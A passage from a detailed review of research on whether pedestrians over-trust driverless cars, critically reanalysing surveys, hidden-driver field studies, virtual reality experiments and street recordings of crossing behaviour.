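| I trust the cars overall | 2.91 |
| Crossing would be safer than in front of a human-driven car | 2.85 |
| Crossing in front of one involves minimal risk | 2.79 |
| I would be comfortable crossing while distracted | 1.89 |

The last rating is the most reassuring, because distracted crossing is one of the main dangers of over-trust. But the data don't support Motamedi and colleagues' conclusion that pedestrians will probably stay alert however much they trust the cars. Comfort with distraction had a loading of 0.67 on the trust scale, so people who trusted the cars more also tended to be more comfortable crossing while distracted. Even with a low average, a small group could be happy to look at their phones while crossing, and the over-trust argument is about this group.

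Attitude was the strongest predictor of intention in Motamedi and colleagues' statistical model. An increase of one standard deviation in attitude went with an increase of 0.65 standard deviations in intention, compared with 0.24 for perceived control and 0.12 for the influence of other pedestrians. However, they defined attitude as how people feel about fully automated cars in general, while Ajzen's theory concerns attitude to the act itself, here crossing. So the result mostly shows that people who like the idea of these cars say they are willing to cross in front of them.

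Trust was related to intention mainly through attitude, but the survey doesn't separate trust from perceived safety very well. The two had a correlation of 0.845, so they shared about 71% of their variance (0.845² ≈ 0.71), while the trust scale shared an average of only 69% with its own questions. By the usual test, a scale should share more variance with its own questions than with another scale. Motamedi and colleagues report that their scales passed this test, but on their published figures the trust scale narrowly fails it. Respondents who said they trusted the cars may have meant little more than that they would feel safe.

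The last of the studies by Winter and colleagues has a similar gap, because they didn't ask participants whether the car would yield. They used two groups of about 400 Americans to build and check a model that explained about 64% of the variation in willingness to cross in front of a stopped driverless car. People were more willing to cross if they were familiar with the cars or found them fun, and less willing if they felt fear or were wary of new technology. A belief that the car would yield could explain several of these answers.

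### Do frequent jaywalkers grow bolder?

Guerra and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a street on which none, half or all of the cars were driverless, and to decide 12 times whether to jaywalk or walk to the nearest traffic lights. The streets varied in width, speed limit, traffic, visibility and distance to the lights. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the three scenarios, so differences between the groups could in principle show the effect of driverless cars.

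When there were no driverless cars in the study, people who already jaywalk more than eight times a week had about 5 times the odds of choosing to jaywalk compared with people who jaywalk fewer than three times a week. The ratio was 5.4 when half the cars were driverless and almost 10 when all were. This looks like evidence that driverless cars embolden the people who already take the most risks.

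The evidence from these ratios is weaker than it looks, because Guerra and colleagues fitted a separate model to each scenario and report no test of whether the ratios differ. On the log-odds scale that the models use, the ratios for the scenarios with no driverless cars and only driverless cars differ by 0.67, with a standard error of about 0.62, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The ratios also compare frequent jaywalkers with infrequent ones on the same street, so they would rise if infrequent jaywalkers became more cautious, even if frequent ones didn't change.

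Combining the published coefficients gives a better idea of how willingness changed. These are the estimated chances that a typical 40-year-old woman would choose to jaywalk in moderate traffic at 25 mph, with the nearest lights 2.5 minutes away:

| Street | Her usual jaywalking | No driverless cars | Half driverless | All driverless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way, two lanes, midday | Under 3 times a week | 36% | 31% | 40% |
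| One-way, two lanes, midday | Over 8 times a week | 74% | 71% | 87% |
| Two-way, three lanes each way, night | Under 3 times a week | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| Two-way, three lanes each way, night | Over 8 times a week | 32% | 29% | 42% |

The frequent jaywalker is more willing to jaywalk when every car is driverless, but the infrequent one hardly changes, and neither becomes more willing when half the cars are driverless. The coefficients are too uncertain for differences of a few percentage points to mean much. The results are compatible with frequent jaywalkers becoming somewhat bolder, but they don't show a general increase in willingness to jaywalk.

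### Is the expected yielding unconditional?

Respondents still treated wide, fast roads as dangerous, even though they had just read that driverless cars stop automatically. Guerra and colleagues found that in the all-driverless scenario, each additional lane cut the odds of jaywalking by 48%, compared with 40% when there were no driverless cars. Each extra mile per hour cut the odds by about 1.8% in every scenario. If people were certain that every car would stop, they would have little reason to care about speed or the number of lanes.

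Poor visibility at night also cut the odds of jaywalking compared with good visibility, by 37% when no cars were driverless and by 52% when all were. Guerra and colleagues interpret this as mistrust. That would make sense if people believed the cars were built to yield but doubted that the cars could detect a pedestrian in the dark. However, this difference between scenarios is also small enough to be due to chance.

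In *Pedestrian profiling based on road crossing decisions*, Shahi, Debnath and colleagues asked 281 people about crossing in front of automated vehicles under different conditions. According to a summary from Coventry University (2025), people considered the slope of the road, the weather, the type of vehicle and its distance when deciding whether to cross. These are sensible considerations, since several of them affect how quickly a vehicle can stop. This suggests that people adjust their trust to the conditions at least somewhat, though an online questionnaire can't show whether they adjust it by the right amount.

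Most of these respondents had rarely or never encountered the cars they were asked about. Respondents in the study by Motamedi and colleagues rated their experience of fully automated cars at 1.67 out of 5. Gill and colleagues collected their data in 2021 and Guerra and colleagues in 2023, well before robotaxis were as widespread as they are now. Among the Philadelphia and Seattle respondents, about a third of those who closely followed news about driverless cars felt safer with them on the road, compared with 8% to 25% of those who knew less.

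Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, reanalysed a 2021 survey of more than 1,200 pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, where companies were already testing the cars. Among car owners, the average safety rating for autonomous vehicles rose from 2.8 out of 5 for people who were not at all familiar with the technology to 4.0 for those who were extremely familiar. This is weak evidence that exposure builds trust, because people who like the technology are also more likely to read about it. The rating also covers the safety of autonomous vehicles in general, not whether people expect them to stop for pedestrians. A more useful poll would ask people who regularly walk among robotaxis in how many of 100 encounters they expect one to stop for them, and then ask the same about human drivers and about crossing at night.

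## Do pedestrians cross differently in front of a car with no driver?

Experiments have had mixed results. In a few, people crossed slightly sooner in front of a driverless car than in front of a human-driven one. In others they hesitated more, and in several there was no clear difference. Most of the differences are small compared with the effect of the time gap to the approaching car, which suggests that pedestrians mainly watch how a car moves, whether or not it has a driver. But most of the studies are too small to rule out a modest effect, and some had no human-driven car for comparison.

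### Hiding the driver

In early 2015, California still required a human operator in the driver's seat of every self-driving car on public streets. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues at Stanford University therefore hid the driver in a car seat costume. It was made of wire mesh and papier-mâché under an ordinary seat cover, with see-through black fabric around the head. The driver steered with the bottom of the wheel. Fake sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car" made the car look self-driving.

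When a pedestrian approached, a coordinator radioed the driver so that the car would arrive just as the person was about to cross. Cameras recorded the encounter. Interviewers then asked general questions about the experience before mentioning that the car had appeared to have no driver.

Rothenbücher and colleagues filmed 67 people on the Stanford campus: 49 at the exit of a car park and 18 at a traffic circle, where the researchers mainly watched cyclists. Of the 30 people they interviewed, 26 (87%) thought the car was driving itself, and 24 had noticed there was no driver. Only two of the 67 clearly avoided the car by walking around it. The researchers concluded that most pedestrians would behave normally around driverless cars.

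This evidence is weaker than it sounds. At the car park exit, pedestrians had the right of way and cars had to stop, so most people would probably have walked in front of a human-driven car too. The study didn't test one, although Jayaraman and colleagues later cited it as finding that people crossed similarly in front of driverless and human-driven cars. The researchers also judged from footage that people crossed normally, and footage would reveal a detour but not a critical gap that was half a second shorter.

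The interviews suggest that people both trusted and distrusted the car, for different reasons. One pedestrian said that crossing had been riskier than they realised because nobody was at the wheel, then added that there were no human errors, only sensors. Others felt uncomfortable or "kept an eye out while crossing". Rothenbücher and colleagues distinguish trust based on what people see in the moment, such as an empty seat, from trust based on what they know about the technology. The over-trust argument concerns trust based on what people think they know, and seeing the empty seat seems to have limited that trust.

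On the second day, the driver approached faster, stopped later and briefly started again just as the pedestrian was about to cross, to imitate a car with unreliable sensors. Some people stopped or slowed and looked for a driver, and the two who walked around the car did so that day. Most people still crossed, and only one seemed upset. That person said a human driver would have provoked a worse reaction. This tolerance could be dangerous if it led people to ignore warning signs, but here the jerky driving made some people more careful.

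Some pedestrians were looking at their phones and didn't see the car until it arrived. They can't have relied on the car being driverless before they noticed it, though an observer might mistake their behavior for over-trust.

A hidden driver also has to imitate a driverless car, and in 2015 there was no agreed style for how one should drive. The Stanford driver deliberately accelerated in a way that would attract attention. Jayaraman and colleagues point out that field experiments like this one also use low speeds for safety. They therefore reveal little about faster roads, where relying on a car to yield is most dangerous.

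Li and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, repeated the method with 130 pedestrians in the Netherlands, this time including an ordinary car, and compared the results with earlier data from the US and Mexico. People behaved differently around the car with the hidden driver. Groups looked at it for longer than people walking alone did, but looked at the ordinary car for less time than they did. Curiosity could explain this, since the Stanford pedestrians photographed the car and talked about it with friends. Over-trust would make people pay less attention to the car, not more, but the extra attention may fade as the novelty wears off.

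In an online study of 101 people, Li and colleagues found that the illusion was less convincing on video. Noticing that there was no driver was the only significant predictor of believing that the car drove itself. This is a problem for experiments that leave somebody in the driver's seat and use signs to suggest the car is automated.

### Leaving somebody in the driver's seat

In *Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles*, Rodríguez Palmeiro (2017) used a car in which someone in the driver's seat pretended to drive while the passenger steered and controlled the speed with a joystick. On a closed road, 24 participants encountered an ordinary car and several versions of the disguised one, including some where the fake driver read a newspaper and others with "self-driving" signs on the roof or on the bonnet and doors.

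The participants' critical gaps and reported stress did not differ significantly between the versions. Yet most participants had noticed the differences in appearance and said these had influenced them.

People may misjudge what influences them, but the experiment could also have missed a real effect. A study in which 24 people each meet both kinds of car has an 80% chance of detecting a change in critical gap only if the average change is about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the change across people. If that standard deviation were one second, the experiment would often miss an average change of less than 0.6 seconds. Also, only about half of the participants, or somewhat more, thought the car was driving itself at least some of the time, so the others were in effect comparing two human-driven cars.

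Other experiments of this kind are also inconclusive. According to Alozi's *Steering the Future* (2023), Dey and colleagues (2019) also worked on a closed road and found no significant difference. Jayaraman and colleagues report that Habibovic and colleagues (2018) found pedestrians were less comfortable crossing in front of an apparently automated car than in front of a human-driven one. That discomfort may not have affected when they crossed.

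In an experiment by Lundgren and colleagues (2017), 12 people said they would be less willing to cross if the driver was asleep or reading a newspaper than if the driver made eye contact. They were also less willing if the driver was just looking ahead, so the reluctance may have more to do with a lack of eye contact than with automation. *Studying pedestrians' crossing behavior when interacting with automated vehicles using virtual reality* (Nuñez Velasco, Farah and colleagues, 2019) points out that the experiment was small and had no statistical tests.

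A later experiment by Nuñez Velasco and others varied the driver separately from whether the car stopped. According to the US Department of Transportation's *In a Simulation, Pedestrians Crossing the Road* (2022), 20 people in virtual reality decided whether to cross between two vehicles 3.5 or 5.5 seconds apart. The second vehicle was an automated car with an attentive driver, a distracted driver or no visible driver. It stopped 2.5 metres before the crossing in half of the trials and continued at 30 km/h in the rest.

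The time gap and whether the car yielded influenced crossing the most. People perceived less risk when the driver was attentive than in the other two conditions. If they had counted on the driverless car to yield, they should have felt at least as safe in front of it as in front of a car with an attentive driver. The US Department of Transportation claims in its headline that pedestrians had a smaller safety margin when there was no driver, but in its list of findings it associates the smaller margin with the shorter time gap.

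### Crossing on a screen

In a 2019 study, Nuñez Velasco and colleagues showed 55 people 32 short 360-degree videos through a virtual reality headset and asked after each one whether they would cross. Either a Volvo or an automated shuttle approached at 10 or 20 km/h, and the video ended when the vehicle was 2 or 4 seconds away. Participants said they would cross in 55.2% of trials with the Volvo and 54.6% of trials with the shuttle when it had no external signal.

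The odds of a yes were 0.98 times as high for the shuttle as for the Volvo, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.26. Starting from 55%, that interval ranges from about 7 percentage points fewer crossings to 6 more. Distance mattered far more. The odds of a yes were 9% as high when the vehicle was 5.6 metres away as when it was 22.2 metres away.

Of the 55 participants, 32 recognised the shuttle as automated. They trusted automated vehicles more than the others did, yet they said yes less often (51.9% of trials, compared with 58.7%). Nuñez Velasco and colleagues suggest that they may have known more about the limits of current vehicles. But these percentages include the trials with the Volvo, and the researchers found no significant interactions between the factors they tested. So the people who recognised the shuttle may just have been more cautious about crossing in general.

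The clearest evidence that people cross sooner in front of driverless cars comes from *Pedestrians' road crossing behaviour in front of automated vehicles* (Razmi Rad, Homem de Almeida Correia and Hagenzieker, 2020). The 60 participants sat at a computer and pressed a key to send an animated pedestrian across a one-lane road to catch a train. The researchers told them that black cars were driverless and that cars of other colours had human drivers. No driver was visible in either, so participants could tell them apart only by colour. They crossed before the car stopped in 70.0% of the trials with driverless cars and 62.8% of the trials with human-driven cars.

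The true effect was probably larger than these 7 points, because zebra crossings made people more willing to cross and were present in half of the trials with human-driven cars but only a third of those with driverless cars. If a zebra crossing had the same effect for both, the difference due to the type of car was about 11 points. Participants crossed in 33% of trials with a time gap of 3 seconds and 76% with a gap of 5 seconds, or about 21 points more for each extra second. So calling a car driverless had about the same effect as lengthening the time gap by half a second.

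This wasn't necessarily over-trust, because the driverless cars did yield more often. They were programmed to yield in six of their nine scenarios, and the human-driven cars in three of their six. The difference held both with and without a zebra crossing. Relying on the driverless cars a little more was therefore sensible in this experiment, whether participants had learned the difference from experience or made a lucky guess.

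Participants may also have got the idea from the study itself. Before the crossings, they read a definition of automated vehicles and rated whether they expected driverless vehicles to identify them better than human drivers would. They also had a train to catch and could not get hurt.

It is unclear whether trust caused the difference. In one statistical model, people who trusted automated vehicles more crossed sooner, but that model treated repeated crossings by the same person as independent. When Razmi Rad and colleagues allowed for differences between individuals, trust was no longer a significant predictor, although the type of car still was. Afterwards, 82% of participants said a driverless car should stop for them at zebra crossings, and only 25% said it should stop for them everywhere.

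*Wait or cross?* summarises a virtual reality experiment by Dommes and colleagues (2021) with 30 younger and 30 older people. Participants started later and took longer to cross in front of driverless cars. But they accepted shorter time gaps when a driverless car gave way in the near lane while human-driven cars approached in the far lane. This combination is worrying because of the danger from cars in the far lane. However, people might do the same when a human driver stops for them. The two age groups did not differ significantly in how receptive they were to driverless cars.

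### Comparing a virtual street with a real one

Jayaraman and colleagues also reported that people behave similarly around driverless and human-driven cars, but their 30 participants encountered only driverless ones. They compared the participants' 540 crossings of a virtual street with published figures for other people crossing real streets in front of human-driven cars.

On the virtual street, people walked at an average of 1.68 metres per second while crossing and 1.52 on the pavement. The published figures were 1.58 and 1.48. The time gaps that people accepted also had similar distributions, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.17. This measure of how much two distributions differ is zero when they are identical. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and averages a distance *d* apart, it is

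divergence = *d*² ÷ (2σ²)

A divergence of 0.17 would then mean that the averages differed by about 0.58 standard deviations (√(2 × 0.17) ≈ 0.58). Many psychologists would call that a medium-sized difference, so it is debatable whether it counts as similar.

Even a perfect match would be hard to interpret. If, for example, people accepted gaps half a second shorter in virtual reality because nothing could hurt them, but half a second longer in front of driverless cars because they distrusted them, the two effects would cancel out and the virtual driverless cars would seem to have no effect. Unlike pedestrians on a real street, the participants also earned a bonus that depended on crossing quickly and keeping their distance from the cars.

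Jayaraman and colleagues' measure of accepted gaps could also make bold crossings look cautious. They timed each gap from the moment a pedestrian stepped into the road until the next car passed her. If she steps out when a car is 2 seconds away, and it takes 4 seconds longer to pass because it stops for her, she appears to have accepted a 6-second gap. Jayaraman and colleagues mainly wanted to show that their model for predicting pedestrians' movements could work outside virtual reality. They acknowledge that pedestrians may still behave differently in virtual reality than on real roads.

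### Driverless vehicles on real streets

Some of the best street comparisons involve shuttle pods. Alozi reports that Madigan and colleagues (2019) analysed 22 hours of video of an automated pod on a two-kilometre route in Greece and France, and found that pedestrians left more space beside it than beside other vehicles. These ordinary people on ordinary streets seem to have been more cautious around the pod. However, the pods looked odd and had dedicated lanes, and leaving more space beside a vehicle is different from waiting for a longer gap in front of it. Hulse, who observed pedestrians around shuttle pods in London, argued that such naturalistic data were still lacking.

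Alozi used sensor recordings from automated cars in Boston, Singapore and Palo Alto. In about five and a half hours of driving, he found 726 conflicts with pedestrians, defined as encounters where the car and the pedestrian came within 5 seconds of each other by at least one of two measures. Pedestrians clearly hesitated in many of them. Alozi suggests that hesitating can make an encounter more dangerous, since a person who stops and starts is harder to avoid.

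His thesis also includes 6,072 conflicts between pedestrians and human-driven cars at six intersections in Bellevue, Washington, which allow a rough comparison. The pedestrian and the car passed an average of 2.43 seconds apart in Bellevue, compared with 2.56 seconds for the automated cars in Boston and Singapore and 2.49 seconds in Palo Alto.

These averages are close, but they are weak evidence about trust. The Bellevue intersections all had traffic lights, while the automated cars also met people on minor streets and between intersections. Both sets of figures leave out passing times above 5 seconds, so they would hardly show a change in how often people kept well clear of the cars. Alozi used the Bellevue data to check his method of predicting crashes and warns against comparing it with the data from the automated cars.

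Alozi and Hussein (2024), in *How do active road users act around autonomous vehicles?*, analysed 1,492 hours of trips by automated cars in the US. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's preferences from their movements. Pedestrians were more cautious than cyclists. The cars usually slowed down and kept their distance, but sometimes behaved inconsistently, which led people to take risky evasive action.

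Alozi and Hussein compared pedestrians with cyclists, so their results don't show whether either group would have been more or less cautious around human-driven cars. The automated cars also carried test drivers. Pedestrians who saw one through the windscreen may have assumed that the test driver was driving or would brake in an emergency. A better test would compare robotaxis that have nobody in the driver's seat with human-driven cars at the same crossings, matched for speed, distance and braking.

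### Why the results disagree

Here are the main comparisons:

| Study | Setting | Sample | Did people know the car was driverless? | Behaviour towards the driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rothenbücher and colleagues | Campus, hidden driver | 67 filmed | 87% of the 30 interviewed thought so | Mostly normal, but no human-driven car tested |
| Li and colleagues | Dutch field study, hidden driver | 130 | They had to notice the missing driver | Different, including how long groups looked |
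| Rodríguez Palmeiro | Closed road, fake driver | 24 | Around half or more thought so | No significant difference in critical gap |
| Nuñez Velasco and colleagues | 360-degree video | 55 | 32 recognised the shuttle | No significant difference in intention |
| Razmi Rad and colleagues | Computer screen | 60 | Yes, from the colour | Crossed sooner |
| Dommes and colleagues | Virtual reality | 60 | Apparently | Hesitated, but accepted shorter gaps in one situation |
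| Jayaraman and colleagues | Virtual street against published street data | 30 | Yes | Roughly similar, but not a direct comparison |
| Madigan and colleagues | Streets, shuttle pod | 22 hours of video | The pod looked distinctive | Left more space |

The studies disagree partly because not all participants knew which cars were driverless. Razmi Rad and colleagues told their participants, while those in Rodríguez Palmeiro's study had to work it out from signs and a distracted driver. If only half of the people in a study think a car is driverless, and the rest cross as usual, the average effect will be half as large. But this difference in knowledge can't explain why some people became more cautious and others bolder.

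How people cross also depends on how the car drives and who has the right of way. At the Stanford car park, people could expect any car to stop, so a driverless car could hardly make them bolder. In Razmi Rad and colleagues' simulation, the driverless cars actually yielded more often, which gave participants a reason to cross sooner.

The format of an experiment can change the result. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues describe work by Farooq, Cherchi and Sobhani (2018), who presented the same scenarios as text, as animated video and in virtual reality. Most participants preferred to cross in front of the automated vehicle in virtual reality, but this preference did not appear with text or video. The vehicles also appeared in different circumstances, so it is unclear how much of the preference was due to automation.

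Several of the disagreements may be smaller than they look. The 7-point difference that Razmi Rad and colleagues measured is only just outside the range that Nuñez Velasco and colleagues' results allow, so the two findings don't conflict much, even though one team reported an effect and the other reported none. Labeling a car as self-driving also had modest but opposite effects in two studies. In the survey by Gill and colleagues, the label made people want an extra 0.4 seconds to feel equally comfortable, while in Razmi Rad and colleagues' simulation it had about the same effect as adding half a second to the time gap.

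As in the surveys, an average can conceal a minority who cross more boldly. If a quarter of pedestrians accepted time gaps one second shorter in front of driverless cars, a quarter waited for gaps one second longer, and the rest didn't change, the average critical gap would stay the same, but the bold quarter would rely more often on the cars to yield. Researchers would need to observe each person many times with both kinds of car to find this group. Most of the experiments here had too few participants, or too few crossings per person, to distinguish a consistently bold pedestrian from one who happened to step out early.

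## What do trusting pedestrians do when a car gives no clear sign of yielding?

People who trust driverless cars more seem to think crossing in front of them is less dangerous, so they may accept slightly shorter time gaps. They may also watch the cars less, but the evidence for this is weaker. The main experiment on the question, a 2019 virtual-reality study by Jayaraman and colleagues, linked trust to several kinds of bold behaviour, but traffic lights could explain most of these links.

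### A car that only stops once you step out

Each of the 30 participants carried three numbered balls, one at a time, across a two-lane, one-way street. This task disguised the researchers' interest in how people crossed. The task took six crossings, and each participant did it six times, once for each combination of driving style (defensive, normal or aggressive) and crossing type (with or without traffic lights).

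All the cars approached at 15.6 metres per second (35 mph). Three-quarters of the gaps between them lasted 3 seconds and the rest lasted 5. Participants took about 3.9 seconds to cross both lanes, so a 5-second gap was long enough even if no car slowed down, but a 3-second gap generally wasn't.

The driving styles differed in how early the cars reacted and in what they did when somebody was waiting to cross:

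| Driving style | Distance at which the car reacts | Person waiting at the roadside | Person in the car's lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 50 m | Slows to 4 m/s | Stops 3 m away |
| Normal | 30 m | Slows to 7 m/s | Stops 2 m away |
| Aggressive | 10 m | Continues at 15.6 m/s | Stops 1 m away |

A participant waiting for a defensive car could see it slow to about a quarter of its speed before she stepped out. An aggressive car gave no such sign, so she could only find out whether it would yield by walking in front of it. The researchers didn't tell participants that the cars would stop for somebody on the road. In training, participants had watched from behind a fence as cars drove past without reacting to them.

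In an experiment for a doctoral thesis, Tzigieras (2025) found that pedestrians use a car's speed and time to arrival, as well as its braking, to judge whether it is stopping. They may therefore think a car is stopping when it isn't braking at all.

### What lowered trust

After each condition, participants rated the cars from 1 to 7 on six qualities, including competence, predictability and dependability. The average rating was 5.68, so they trusted the cars a fair amount. Participants trusted the cars less when they found the driving more aggressive (a correlation of −0.47) and more when there were traffic lights (0.33).

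Aggressive driving also reduced trust less at crossings with traffic lights, probably because participants expected the cars to obey a red light however they drove. In Jayaraman and colleagues' full statistical model, aggressive driving has a coefficient of −1.08, and the traffic light offsets 0.40 of it. If the model codes the light as 0 or 1, as the paper's descriptive statistics do, about 63% of the effect remains. Their conclusion that trust at these crossings was "unaffected by the driving behavior" is therefore too strong.

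These trust scores don't measure how strongly people expect a car to yield, since a car that never yields could score well on predictability. Zou, Ogle and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles*, had 50 people cross virtual multilane roads away from any marked crossing. Some of the driverless cars never yielded. Others yielded only if the pedestrian moved into their path, and kept going if she hesitated. In most cases participants could tell which kind of car they were facing from a coloured light, whose meaning they had learned beforehand. After 27 trials, their trust in the cars' ability to detect and deal with pedestrians had risen significantly. There was no comparison group, so some of the increase may have come simply from taking part in an experiment like this. Still, the result suggests that people can keep trusting a car that doesn't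 yield, at least if they know what to expect.

### Bolder people, or just a traffic light?

In conditions with higher average trust, participants passed closer to the cars, jaywalked for longer and waited longer before crossing. With one extra unit of trust, the distance to the car fell from about 7.6 to 3.2 metres and jaywalking time rose by about 48%. The paper reports both measures as logarithms without stating the base. These figures assume base 10, which fits the time participants took to cross two lanes. Trust was unrelated to walking speed.

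The paper gives the extra waiting time per unit of trust as 0.18 seconds in the text but 4.26 seconds in the table. The table is almost certainly right, because its standard error and confidence interval both fit 4.26. The total time participants took to finish the task also rose by 32 seconds per unit of trust. Waiting an extra 4.26 seconds at each of the six crossings would account for about 26 of those seconds, while waiting an extra 0.18 seconds would account for only about one.

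Waits were much longer in the conditions with more trust, which is surprising if trust makes people bolder. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that trusting participants felt less worried and were in less of a hurry. A simpler explanation is that they were waiting for the lights to change, since trust was higher at the crossings with lights. The researchers used the average trust in each of the six conditions, not each person's own rating, so they were comparing conditions rather than trusting and distrustful people. The cars had a green or yellow light for 23 seconds of each 38-second cycle, so somebody who arrived at a random moment and pressed the button would wait about 7 seconds on average.

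The lights could also explain the other two results. The researchers measured the distance to the nearest car in a lane at the moment the participant entered that lane. At a red light, the cars stopped 1 to 3 metres from the middle of the crossing. A participant who waited for the signal and then walked in front of stationary cars, which is about the safest way to cross, would therefore seem to be passing dangerously close. Jaywalking time included crossing while the pedestrian signal was red, which can only happen where there is a signal. (The paper has "unsignalized" at this point, apparently by mistake.)

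Trust may still have made some participants bolder. To find out, a researcher would have to compare more and less trusting people at the same type of crossing, facing cars with the same driving style. Jayaraman and colleagues published their data, so this should be possible, but the answer would be rough because the study had only 30 participants, aged 18 to 30.

Even a real link wouldn't prove over-trust. Jayaraman and colleagues describe passing close to the cars and jaywalking as examples of it, but they designed the cars to stop for anyone on the road, although an aggressive car at full speed didn't have enough braking distance to stop in time. The cars were also virtual and couldn't hurt anybody. Participants were therefore mostly right to rely on them to yield. On a real street, the same boldness would be a mistake in front of a car that hadn't detected the pedestrian.

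### Do trusting pedestrians watch the cars less?

An eye tracker in the headset recorded where participants looked. When they trusted the cars more, they spent less of their crossing time looking at approaching ones. The correlation was −0.34 for normal driving, −0.25 for aggressive driving and −0.23 for defensive driving, though the last was not statistically significant. While participants were still waiting to cross, when looking matters most, trust was not significantly correlated with looking at approaching cars for any driving style.

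Traffic lights also make these results harder to interpret. Jayaraman and colleagues analysed each driving style separately and looked at changes within each person. Each participant rated each style only twice, once at a crossing with lights and once at a crossing without them, so any change in trust was between those two crossings. They cite research by Tom and Granié on human-driven cars, which found that pedestrians look at vehicles less where there are lights. Participants may have looked away and reported more trust because the lights showed them when to cross.

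The correlations of −0.34 and −0.25 may also be less reliable than they look. If each person contributed two data points per driving style, as the description implies, a correlation of this kind among 30 people has to be stronger than about ±0.36 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and both are weaker than that.

Comparing the driving styles gives the opposite pattern. Participants trusted the aggressive cars least but spent only 13.4% of their time looking at them as they approached, compared with 18.1% for normal cars and 25.0% for defensive ones. This is probably mainly because the aggressive cars were in view for less time. A car covers 50 metres in about 3 seconds at full speed, but takes over 12 seconds at 4 metres per second, the speed to which defensive cars slowed. When there were no cars on the road, participants spent more time checking for aggressive cars (4.4%) than for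 defensive ones (2.0%), which fits with their being wary of them. Total looking time is therefore a poor measure of trust unless the cars are in view for equally long.

A Korean experiment has similar problems. In *Gentlemen on the Road*, Lee, Rhee and colleagues (2020) had 37 people cross virtual one-lane roads without traffic lights. The driverless cars braked hard, braked gently or didn't yield at all. The headset recorded the direction of each participant's head five times a second, and a clustering algorithm sorted the recordings into six patterns.

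When a large vehicle didn't yield, participants faced ahead the whole time in 57% of the recordings. When a small car didn't yield, they did so in only 23%, and most often (39%) they turned towards the car as it approached. Lee and colleagues conclude that pedestrians pay less attention to a car despite knowing that it is driverless, but they didn't test any human-driven cars. They also counted any angle up to 55 degrees to either side as facing ahead, so some of these participants could have been watching the car out of the corner of their eye.

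Three experts interpreted turning away from the car as high trust and turning towards it as low trust, but the study didn't measure trust itself. The interviews suggest other explanations. Some participants said they were more careful because they couldn't see a driver, and one assumed that the car wouldn't yield. Others said the virtual cars made them willing to take risks such as crossing without looking, which may have more to do with the cars being virtual than driverless.

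Lee and colleagues think that participants deliberately avoided looking at the car in the hope that it would yield. They include a photograph of a man in Korea who seems to be doing this to a human driver. Looking away makes sense in a game of chicken, because a driver can't stare down someone who isn't looking. A pedestrian who does this is relying on the car to yield, but she may not be confident that it will.

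Gentle braking seems to have caused the most uncertainty. Participants said they took longer to work out whether a car was stopping for them when it braked gently. With small cars, they took an average of 8.9 seconds to cross when the car braked gently and 8.4 seconds when it braked hard, although individual times varied by several seconds.

### Do they accept shorter gaps?

Two large Chinese surveys offer more direct evidence on gaps. *Wait or cross?* summarises one by Feng and colleagues (2024), who showed 589 people virtual videos of driverless vehicles at an unsignalised two-lane crossing. They used a choice model to infer trust and perceived risk from questionnaire responses and estimate how each affected the decision to cross. People with more trust were more willing to cross, and those who perceived more risk were less willing. The summary doesn't give the size of either effect.

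In *Wait or cross?*, 603 participants watched a video, from a pedestrian's point of view, of nine automated trucks driving at a constant 20 km/h along a single-lane road with no marked crossing. The trucks never showed any sign of yielding. The gaps between them grew from 2 to 9 seconds, and participants pressed a button when they would cross. On average they accepted a gap of 5.35 seconds (standard deviation 1.43 seconds). About 10% accepted a gap of 3 seconds or less.

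The researchers used a structural equation model, which estimates several connected relationships at once. Here are the main results, in standard deviations:

| Relationship | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Trust in automated trucks → perceived risk | −0.17 |
| Perceived risk → gap accepted | 0.49 |
| Trust → gap accepted, directly | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Trust → gap accepted, through perceived risk | −0.08 |

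*Wait or cross?* reports that perceived risk fully mediated the effect of trust, meaning that trusting people accepted shorter gaps only because crossing seemed less dangerous to them. The effect was tiny. Each standard deviation of extra trust went with a gap about 0.11 seconds shorter (−0.08 times the standard deviation of 1.43 seconds). A habit of breaking traffic rules had about twice that effect.

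The explanation is also less certain because participants rated the risk after choosing a gap, so people who had crossed early may have played down the danger to justify their choice. And because the gaps kept growing, anyone who got impatient would have chosen a short one, whatever they thought of the trucks.

It is also unclear how many participants were relying on the trucks to yield. The paper calls the intervals between trucks both gaps and headways, and a headway is normally measured from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next. Each truck was 9.5 metres long and took 1.7 seconds to pass, so a 3-second headway would leave the road clear for only 1.3 seconds. Few people could cross a lane in that time, so those who chose it would have needed the truck to slow down. If the 3 seconds were measured from the back of one truck to the front of the next, most people could have walked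 across without the truck slowing down.

In both surveys, people watched a video and indicated what they would do, which is closer to a stated intention than to actual crossing. *Wait or cross?* describes other experiments in which people accepted short gaps for reasons that had little to do with trust. In a virtual reality study by Woodman and colleagues (2019), the 28 participants were more likely to accept short gaps between driverless vehicles in a shared space without pavements or road markings than on an ordinary road, even though they felt less safe in the shared space.

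Tian and colleagues (2022) tested 60 people with pairs of automated vehicles travelling at constant speeds of 25 to 35 mph. People accepted shorter time gaps when the vehicles were faster. A vehicle 4 seconds away is at a distance of about 45 metres at 25 mph but 63 metres at 35 mph, and the more distant one appears to grow more slowly as it approaches. Tian and colleagues found that this visual effect could largely explain the riskier crossings. An observer could not tell a pedestrian who misjudges a fast car in this way from one who trusts it too much.

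## Can signals on the car cause over-trust?

Signals on the car can cause over-trust in a simulator. When people know, or think they know, that a light on the car means it is yielding, a sizeable minority step out even if the car isn't slowing down. Nobody seems to have shown this on a real street, where many pedestrians don't notice the signal until they are already crossing. This over-trust is also narrower than a belief that driverless cars always yield. In the main experiment, people trusted the light, but they hardly ever stepped out in front of the same car when it kept driving with the light off.

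### Replacing the driver's nod

A nod or a wave can settle several things at once. Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *On face value*, list them as whether the driver has seen the pedestrian, whether the driver will give way and when the car will set off again. External signals are supposed to convey the same things without a driver. The main kinds are:

- Light bands around the windscreen or body, which pulse or change when the car yields. People have to learn what they mean.
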